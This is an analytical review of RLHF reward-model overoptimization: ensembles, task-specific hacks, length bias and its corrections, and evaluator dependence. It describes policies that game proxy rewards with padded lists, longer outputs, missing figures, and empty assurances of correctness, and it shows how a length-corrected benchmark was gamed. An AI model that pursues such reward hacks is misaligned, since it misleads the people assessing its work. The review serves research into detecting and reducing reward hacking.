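In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' gold-model design to instructions from AlpacaFarm. A 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better of two answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on its choices. Human labelers often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the pairs deliberately mislabeled.

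Each ensemble normally had five reward models, all starting from the same pretrained model and learning from identical data. Only the random seed differed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the members' scores for an output, the three rules for combining them were

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - w\,\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i).$$

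The worst-case rule gives a high score only if every member of the ensemble does. The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement among members, scaled by the constant $w$.

Best-of-n sampling used values of n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization. The plain mean overoptimized with noisy labels but still beat single reward models.

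With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. An appendix gives more modest-looking win rates for the same noisy best-of-n experiment. The gold model scored the ensembles' answers higher than those of single reward models about 58% of the time, with almost no difference between the three rules. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the uncertainty-weighted rule.

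Coste and colleagues suggested that others replicate the result on other RLHF datasets and with larger models.

### The same remedy with human labels and a factuality reward

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on TL;DR summaries, the Anthropic helpfulness dialogues and XSum with a factuality reward. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

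Having so many near-copies made it possible to measure underspecification. A reward model is underspecified if its training data don't determine how it should score outputs unlike those in the data. The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary validation pairs. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on the dialogues, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

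The reward models gave different scores to outputs that one of them had selected. At the largest size, the TL;DR reward models gave an average summary a score of 0.67. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its own picks at 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored those picks at 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs scored them at 2.35. Judged by the models from other runs, about a quarter of the apparent gain was not real. For the dialogues, where the model picked the best of 32 replies, about a fifth was not real.

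Coste and colleagues had seen a similar sign of underspecification. In one of their ensembles, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Validation accuracy or loss therefore poorly predicts which reward models will overoptimize.

Taking the minimum or median of several scores requires a shared zero point, which preference training doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero. They then built ensembles of five models that differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds.

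The table gives best-of-n win rates against the supervised model, with the mean as the combining rule. The evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble across fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble across pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, n = 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, n = 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
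| TL;DR, n = 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped in every row, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. The advantage over a single model is somewhat larger on TL;DR, but n was also larger there, so the difference may not be due to the task. Using a larger model helped about as much as ensembling. On TL;DR, a single 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs (85.3% versus 85.0%), while on the dialogues the five smaller models did slightly better.

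The benefit was more visible in reinforcement learning, where policies move much further from the supervised model. On the dialogues, with the smallest reward models, cutting the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model. For policies trained on the ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

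On XSum, ensembles gave only a small improvement, and the choice of seeds made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a factuality reward has a simple solution, a very short summary, which every reward model rates highly. If all the models in an ensemble reward the same shortcut, combining them can't add much.

### A different hack on each task

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning with the 770-million-parameter reward models. They found changes on all three tasks that the ensemble across pretraining seeds did not prevent:

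- On the helpfulness dialogues, answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list format, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the post. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
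- On XSum, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The amount of copying on TL;DR is hard to judge from the measure used, which was the longest sequence of characters that a summary shares with its post. That sequence also doubled in length, but if summaries are twice as long, this could happen without any increase in the proportion they copy.

TL;DR and XSum are both summarization tasks, but the policies' summaries grew longer on TL;DR and shorter on XSum. A length penalty would therefore counter the hack on TL;DR and encourage the one on XSum. Knowing that a task is summarization is not enough to predict the hack, and one would at least need to know what the reward measures.

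It is also less certain that all these changes made the outputs worse, because Eisenstein and colleagues had no human ratings of the outputs. They call the changes reward hacks because the outputs moved far outside the range of the preference data, in a direction that the labels supported weakly or not at all. Some readers may like a list, but a news summary without its figures has lost information.

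### Errors that all the reward models share

An invented example shows why an ensemble can stop one kind of error and miss another. Five reward models score three answers to the same question:

| Answer | True quality | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Off-topic | 0.0 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 5.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
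| Padded list | 0.2 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

One model overrates the off-topic answer so much that its mean score exceeds that of the correct answer. The worst-case rule corrects this, as would a penalty for differences between the models' scores. But all five models overrate the padded list by about the same amount, and their scores for it vary no more than their scores for the correct answer, so the list wins under every rule.

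Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in general terms. Let each model's score be true quality plus a shared error $c$ plus an individual error $u_i$, all independent, with the same variance for each $u_i$. The variance of the mean score's error and the expected disagreement among $k$ models are then

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

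If both kinds of error have a variance of 1, a single model's error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. Disagreement between models doesn't depend on the shared error, so a penalty for disagreement can't correct it.

They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Every reward model would return the same scores if lists were better than assumed and the shared error correspondingly smaller. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human rating or an answer key. More encouragingly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on a proxy also does well on the gold reward if the two rewards are close enough on average. Averaging reward models brings the proxy closer to the gold reward, but it can't close the gap completely when the models share an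 error.

Optimization makes the problem worse. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data. Training moves the policy's outputs into that region, where all the reward models may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

The samples published by Coste and colleagues may include an error that ensembles can't fix. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. Answers optimized against ensembles avoided the repetition, but they put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, depending on the combining rule and optimization method. The researchers describe the samples from the conservative rules as strong. Reward models of this size probably can't detect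 wrong distances, so adding more of them would not help.

Shared errors can come from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same dataset, Skywork, and found that reward models can turn modest imbalances in such data into exaggerated preferences. Such imbalances can't fully explain the lists in the helpfulness dialogues, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

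Pretraining is another possible source. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. This is underspecification again, because the base model determines what the preferences leave open. The five T5 models had different seeds but were pretrained on the same corpus, so they may well have inherited common tendencies.

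An experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, suggests that combining evaluators from different model families isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a policy according to how confidently evaluators answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy first rose above 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

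Outside evidence worked much better. When the evaluator saw the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. These evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on preferences, so the experiment isn't a direct replication. Unlike either 2023 study, however, it used an answer key to measure true quality.

Under light optimization on the same dataset, ensembles still helped a little. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers from a weak model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points more than using a single evaluator. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the problems. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean.

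### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The kind of ensemble can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. Their reward models differed only in fine-tuning seeds, and Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of ensemble less effective.

Eisenstein and colleagues point to differences in training length. They trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues recorded scores along a single run of 3,000 PPO steps. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring outputs available at its KL divergence. But Coste and colleagues extended one experiment, with noisy labels and a small KL penalty, to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold scores remained stable, so short training does not explain the good result in that setting.

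The source of the labels could matter a great deal, but neither study isolates its effect. On AlpacaFarm, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any error it passed on to the proxies would not show up in the scores. The ensembles kept their advantage even when 35% of the pairs were mislabeled at random, which simulates disagreement among people but not the mistakes they share. A direct test would compare reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on synthetic labels for the same pairs.

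The task clearly affects which hack appears, and it may also affect how much an ensemble helps. The weak result on XSum is some evidence for the second effect, but XSum differed from the other tasks in both its texts and its reward models, which were factuality classifiers trained without preference pairs. The AlpacaFarm instructions are closer to the helpfulness dialogues than to either kind of summary, so the task alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

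The evaluator is the one factor that the evidence separates from the others, because Eisenstein and colleagues scored the same policies in two ways. According to the larger T5 reward model, policies trained on ensembles of 3-billion-parameter reward models kept improving up to the loosest KL penalty, on both TL;DR and the dialogues. The other evaluator was PaLM-2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. The researchers prompted it to compare each output with the supervised model's, in both orders to cancel any effect of position. It too favored ensembles over single reward models, but it showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. (The comparison isn't exact, since the T5 figures are average scores and the PaLM-2 figures are win rates.)

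If the larger reward model had been the only evaluator, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the largest ensembles would have looked like a nearly complete solution here too. The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Ensembles remove much of the error specific to one reward model, and evaluating with a related reward model can show this. Such an evaluation is much less likely to reveal errors that the related model shares with the ensemble.

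The studies also differ on which combining rule is best. The conservative rules did better on AlpacaFarm with noisy labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues usually found the mean at or near the top. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) suggests that the model may matter more than the task. It compared its own method with all three rules on four chat datasets, using GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama2-7B, the worst-case rule was the strongest competitor on all four datasets, and with Mistral-7B the mean was. The evidence is indirect because the paper doesn't compare the rules with one another and was written to promote a different method.

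### Changing the prompts but not the reward model

In a more recent report, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers varied the prompts while keeping a single reward model. They trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, with RLHF last because they considered its reward the easiest to hack. An open 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores, and they considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts.

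The choice of prompts changed which other skills suffered. Training on the unfiltered Anthropic dialogues (helpful and harmless together) noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's difficulty in scoring complex requests reliably.

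For the final run, the researchers returned to the Anthropic prompts after removing the examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, about a third of the total. Win rates on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM to judge responses to open-ended prompts, rose by 6 percentage points for hard prompts and 14 for creative writing. Scores on the instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks they monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

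This comes close to the experiment that would isolate the effect of the task, but the report gives no figures for the failed runs. It is also unclear whether reward hacking caused the lost skills, because a policy trained only on short chat prompts might get worse at coding even with a perfect reward.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for hacking more directly. They added five million prompts to the original one million and saw no improvement. Their reward model compared each output with a reference answer, and it rated the policy's output above the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read these outputs and found that many were hacks and worse than the reference. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores, so they kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the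 new prompts.

The paper also reports that coding scores rose steadily during training, while scores for creative writing and instruction following rose and then fell. For mathematics, it describes both patterns. But the coding prompts were rewarded using unit tests, and the creative writing prompts using only a comparison with another model output, so the difference could come from the reward as easily as from the task.

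## How much of the measured improvement is output length

Policies trained with RLHF often write longer outputs than the supervised models they start from. In the ensemble experiments, TL;DR summaries doubled in length, although summaries trained for factuality got shorter. Because length is easy to count, researchers can ask fairly precisely how much of the improvement would remain if output length had not changed.

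Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from output length in 2023, using 7-billion-parameter Llama policies trained with PPO. They used questions from WebGPT and StackExchange, as well as RLCD, a set of multi-turn conversations built from prompts in the Anthropic dialogues. RLCD has no human labels. A language model writes both replies in each pair, and the rejected reply is the one it was prompted to make, for example, unhelpful.

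### Splitting the reward gain by length

They sorted the outputs of the supervised model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket $b$, they subtracted the supervised model's average reward from the policy's, and they averaged these differences with a weight $w_b$ for the number of outputs in the bucket. Dividing by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that length does not account for:

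$$\text{non-length share} = \frac{\sum_b w_b\,(\bar r_{b,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_{b,\text{sup}})}{\bar r_{\text{PPO}} - \bar r_{\text{sup}}}.$$

In a made-up example with two length buckets, the supervised model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1. After training, the policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The average within each bucket rises by only 0.1, so 0.1/0.7, or 14%, of the gain is not due to length. The rest comes from writing more long answers.

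| Task | Total gain | Gain within buckets | Non-length share | Same share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |
| StackExchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |

(The rounded StackExchange figures give 54%; the paper reports 53.4%.) Ordinary training lengthened the WebGPT and StackExchange outputs so much that few buckets contained outputs from both models, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong. The last column shows those results. The small overlap makes the 2% for WebGPT uncertain, but the 15% with the stronger penalty is still low.

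Singhal and colleagues attribute the StackExchange figure mainly to the length limit. The supervised model's answers already averaged 203 tokens and sampling stopped at about 256, so they had little room to grow. WebGPT answers had much more room and grew from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. They did not test the two explanations against each other, but they note in an appendix that the StackExchange policy tended to write without stopping after PPO, which supports the first. With a higher limit, the share of the improvement not explained by length might well have been smaller.

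### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and trained policies with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an output has exactly $L$ tokens. The target $L$ was 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for StackExchange. The evaluator was AlpacaFarm's set of simulated annotators, which are prompted OpenAI models. The table shows win rates against the supervised model on 500 prompts, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

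| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of 8 supervised outputs | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The first two rows are practically the same, so by this evaluator's measure, training with a learned reward model gained no more than training for a length target. The last row shows that length alone does not explain the gains on WebGPT and RLCD. On those tasks, the longest of eight outputs did about as well as an ordinary one, even though it was longer than the outputs of the length-trained policy. Training for length must therefore have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the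 policy reaches the target by becoming more descriptive. StackExchange was the only task where picking the longest output worked about as well as training.

The reward models' scores correlated strongly with output length. Among eight outputs for the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on StackExchange. The preference data favored longer outputs much less strongly, with the longer output preferred in 56%, 63% and 60% of pairs respectively. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance in its preference data but the highest correlation in its reward model.

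To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A reward model that learns little else from its data may rely on the few pairs where length predicts the preferred output, and the WebGPT reward model agreed with only 61.5% of held-out labels.

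The effect also depends on what the reward measures. Short refusals are usually harmless, and the scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels correlated with length at about −0.3. PPO against that model did not lengthen the outputs.

Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies, and none worked on every task:

- A length penalty during PPO cut RLCD outputs from 94 tokens to 72, but on WebGPT and StackExchange the policy failed to learn.
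- Leaving long outputs out of training gave WebGPT answers of 127 tokens that were about as good as standard PPO's, but failed on the other two tasks.
- Balancing the preference data by length reduced the StackExchange answers to 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and the evaluator preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

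### How much room the task leaves

A policy can exploit a preference for longer outputs only if the task lets it write more. How much it can exploit this preference depends on the generation limit, the length of the supervised model's outputs, and the range of lengths in the preference data.

Length can still affect results on TL;DR, even though its reference summaries have at most 48 tokens, because this cap covers only the examples that the supervised model imitates. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reports summaries of up to 169 tokens in the preference data, using a different tokenizer that counts 53 tokens in the longest reference. The reward model therefore learns from summaries up to three times as long as any reference. The median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30, so the labels favor longer summaries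 only slightly.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that a TL;DR policy's summaries averaged 51 tokens with a KL penalty and 220 without one. GPT-4 gave the penalized policy a win rate of 58% and the unpenalized one 42%. At 220 tokens, the extra words apparently made the summaries worse even for an LLM judge.

| Task | Length in the data | Supervised model | Trained policy | Source |
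|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | References up to 48 tokens; preference data up to 169 | | 51 tokens with a KL penalty, 220 without | Huang and colleagues; Shen and colleagues |
| RLCD | 45 tokens on average | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | Singhal and colleagues |
| WebGPT | 169 tokens on average | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | Singhal and colleagues |
| StackExchange | 236 tokens on average | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | Singhal and colleagues |
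| Anthropic dialogues | | 513 characters | 689 characters | Shen and colleagues |

(The last row is for a policy based on the Alpaca model. The paper gives no unit, but characters seem likely because it capped outputs at 512 tokens.)

A summarization task does not by itself keep outputs short. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), early trials produced summaries up to five times the target length. The remedy was an extra reward that equals 1 at the target length and falls exponentially on either side, to 0.37 at twice the target.

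Some of the growth in output length may come from the code rather than the reward. Huang and colleagues point out that many implementations use the same marker for the end of a text and for the padding after it. Supervised training then ignores the marker, so the model never learns to stop. Differences in output length between studies can therefore reflect such details of the code as well as differences between tasks.

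### Whether longer answers are better answers

If a policy's answers get longer because they include more content, such as an explanation of its reasoning or a second cause, the bucket method attributes the whole gain to length. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to optimize, since longer answers can be more informative.

There is good evidence from summarization that output length accounts for some of the measured improvement. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens, and report that their policies wrote longer summaries than the references because labelers preferred them. A summary that short has to leave out things the reader wants to know. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, they estimated that their policies would have scored higher with longer summaries. On TL;DR, however, the policy trained on human feedback beat the supervised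 model at every length they examined, so length can't explain the whole improvement there.

This differs from the result for WebGPT, but Stiennon and colleagues measured what people preferred, while Singhal and colleagues decomposed a reward model's scores. A policy could well gain real quality within each length bucket without that gain showing up in a poor reward model's scores.

Longer outputs do not always win. The 220-token TL;DR summaries lost to the 51-token ones, and the 257-token StackExchange answers lost to the 148-token ones. An answer can also become longer and better for separate reasons, as one WebGPT sample shows. The question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The supervised model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails in its first few words, which account for all of the improvement, and then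 went on for several sentences about glass, cups, sand and salt.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labelers which summary made better use of its length, and length then had no significant effect on their judgments. The usual preference for longer outputs therefore comes partly from asking people which output is better without telling them how to value brevity.

### Corrections and what they assume

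Corrections for output length change either the evaluation or the reward, and all of them require an assumption about which part of the length effect is illegitimate.

Results on AlpacaEval show why evaluation needs a correction for length. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was told to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

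They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{s.d.}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, s.d. is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the middle term to zero, which predicts what the judge would have preferred had the answers been equally long. Suppose a model is no better than the baseline apart from length, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi = 1$. The raw win rate is then $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%, and the controlled one is 50%.

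The correction reduced the range between concise and detailed prompts to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.07). As Dubois and colleagues state, the correction assumes that one wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length, so a model that is better because it is more thorough loses credit for that.

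The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to the answers' short length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

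*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) corrects the reward model for length. The model has two output layers, one for length and one for quality, and training fits the sum of their scores to human preferences. An additional loss term strengthens the length score's correlation with length and weakens the quality score's. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings, the correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.03, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies with similar average output lengths and preferred the ones trained with ODIN.

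Yet the quality score still favored longer answers. It agreed with people's preferences in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the longer answer received the higher score in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. The correlation with length is near zero because it pools answers to different prompts. A policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, where the score clearly still favored length. Some of this preference may be justified, since people also usually preferred the longer answer.

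*Loose lips sink ships* tries to reduce length bias without measuring length. Its method trains a large reward model together with a small one, multiplies their outputs (a "product of experts") and discards the small one before PPO. Adding noise to the small model's inputs should limit it to learning crude features such as length. The 689-character replies in the table shrank to 586 characters, and people preferred the shorter replies to the ordinary policy's by 57% to 43%, with ties counted as half. However, the correlation with length fell only modestly, for example from 0.26 to 0.24 for a LLaMA reward model. The small model may also have learned some real aspects of quality, since in one comparison it was almost as accurate as the main model at every size.

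Even a successful correction for length can cause damage elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts with per-token penalties of different strengths. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. RLHF without the penalty did not change TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the loss.

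Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift from one hack to another. Reward models already tend to penalize hedging, and a length penalty discourages it further because hedging adds words. The experiment also supports the objection that length can be useful, because the words the penalty removed may have helped the model answer correctly. A shorter average response is not enough to show that a correction worked. None of the 30 papers on correcting reward biases that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough about side effects to show that its correction worked.

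### Length bias in current reward models

The correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 are for 2023 reward models, each trained on a single dataset. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. For GSM8K math problems, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The table's last column shows the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a benchmark that mixes chat, safety and reasoning prompts.

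| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Correlation with length on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |

DeBERTa could not tell right from wrong at equal length but strongly favored the verbose answers. The newer models did the opposite and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data. (If the rewriting introduced mistakes, part of the drop would be justified.)

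But on RewardBench2, the same newer models gave higher scores to longer responses. The two results are compatible because the math test holds correctness fixed, while the benchmark mixes prompts and answers of varying quality. So it makes little sense to call one of these reward models biased toward long or short outputs without naming the task.

The same problem affects corrections. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise math answers, and removed it. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose math answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its correlation with length on RewardBench2 from 0.37 to 0.44. They regard the higher correlation as the intended effect on a model that penalizes length too much. Someone who looked only at RewardBench2 might have concluded that the model needed the opposite correction. Fein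 and colleagues derived a new direction from AlpacaEval data for choosing among answers to AlpacaEval prompts.

In that setting, with 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length was only 0.10 across the five models before any correction. The prompts and policies differ from those of 2023, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the length bias that a policy can exploit within a prompt seems to have become much weaker. Lamparth and colleagues found that a correction can make this bias worse again. A published method that adjusts scores by length reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts, all four newer models then tended to score shorter answers higher, three of them with a stronger correlation than before.

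For models trained to reason, the effect of length depends on the source of the reward. A checker that compares only the final answer with a key gives no credit for extra words, so longer reasoning can raise the reward only by producing more correct answers. The bucket method would still attribute this gain to length, even though the improvement was real. If another language model judges the solution, padding can raise the reward, as Rentschler and Roberts found on GSM8K.

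## How the verdict changes with the evaluator

Padding that raises a response's score with one evaluator may lower it or leave it unchanged with another, so how much reward hacking a study finds depends partly on the evaluator. In the ensemble experiments, for example, the same policies showed more hacking when PaLM-2 evaluated them than when a larger reward model did.

Two evaluators can rank the same policies in opposite orders even if they have the same taste. Suppose two policies answer 100 home-repair questions. Policy A writes cautious answers, 90 of them correct, and Policy B writes confident answers, 70 of them correct, with independent errors. Both evaluators choose the confident answer 60% of the time when they see no difference in correctness. When only one answer is correct, the hurried evaluator notices 20% of the time and the careful one 90%. The hurried evaluator therefore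 chooses B in about 57% of comparisons, while the careful one chooses A in about 52%.

| Case | Questions | Hurried evaluator prefers B | Careful evaluator prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 66 | 60% | 60% |
| Only A right | 27 | 48% | 6% |
| Only B right | 7 | 68% | 96% |
| All questions | 100 | 57% | 48% |

The hurried evaluator ranks B first and the careful one ranks A first. An answer key would put A ahead by 20 points, so even the careful evaluator greatly understates A's lead. The two evaluators would agree on questions that both policies always answer correctly. The choice of evaluator therefore matters most on tasks where policies make errors that take effort to notice.

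### Reward models of equal accuracy

Developers usually assess a reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the better output the higher score. RewardBench, an early benchmark of this kind, covers chat, safety and reasoning, and *RightDiff* (2026) still reports accuracy on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that the gold-standard test is to run RLHF in full and examine the resulting policy, but that this is prohibitively expensive.

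Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized a policy against each reward model and computed

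$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

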